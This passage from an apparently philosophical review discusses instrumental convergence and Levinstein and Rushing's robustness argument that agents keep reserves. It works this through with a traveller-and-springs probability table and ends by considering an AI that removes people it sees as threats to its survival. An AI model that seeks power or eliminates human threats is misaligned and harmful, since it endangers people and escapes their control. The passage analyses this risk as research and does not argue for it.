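This reply works for an observer who really is ignorant, but it doesn't help much with systems people have trained for a purpose. There, the dispute is about how reliably training produces the intended goals. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence that the model understood the problem, but a conversation can't show how a capable agent would act when breaking a rule would achieve its goal.

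Other philosophers also disagree about instrumental convergence. Sharadin argues that the leading accounts of what it means to promote a goal undermine the worrying conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still count it among the main challenges to aligning AI systems with human values.

### Reserves against surprises

Uncertainty about the world is another reason, besides random goals, to expect agents to value options. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) keep the goal fixed and let the world vary. They imagine two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can still catch the flight. Power in this sense is the ability to reach one's goal despite unforeseen events. Thorstad's objection to rearranged goals doesn't apply to this argument, because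 it doesn't rearrange goals.

This is the strongest argument for expecting agents to keep reserves, and it gives the traveller a specific reason to save fuel. Suppose the traveller needs water and each of the thirteen places has a spring. Each spring has an even chance of drying up permanently within a year. The table shows the chance that the traveller has no working spring within reach after that year, first if springs fail independently and then if a drought hits a whole region at once.

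| Version and choice | Springs fail independently | Whole regions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, stay with the fuel | 1 in 8,192 | 1 in 4 |
| Lasting, cross | 1 in 512 | 1 in 2 |
| Expiring, stay | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 |
| Expiring, cross | 1 in 512 | 1 in 2 |

In the lasting version, staying is safer in both cases. When springs fail independently, the traveller is unlikely to run out of water anyway, so keeping the fuel adds little. When whole regions fail, keeping it halves the risk. Unlike an agent that simply maximises empowerment, the traveller also knows to stop saving the fuel and cross once the home springs have dried up.

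In the expiring version, the traveller can't keep a reserve. Crossing is then much safer if springs fail independently, because the far region has more of them, but it makes no difference if whole regions fail. A robust plan can therefore include an irreversible move. Levinstein and Rushing use control of the centre in chess as an example of a position that helps whatever the opponent does later, and players usually gain it by advancing pawns, which can't move back.

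Reserves also have drawbacks, and some goals don't need them. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home can just make one. Levinstein and Rushing describe a mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million but might not give up years of research to get rich. They also acknowledge that an agent might choose a fragile plan for a small chance of extreme success.

For similar reasons, Levinstein and Rushing don't think robustness always leads an agent to seize resources that people need. An AI system calculating digits of pi might want chip factories, or it might do better to support an economy that can repair and improve them. But if it saw people as a threat to its survival, robustness could favour removing that threat permanently. Their personal estimate is about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity.
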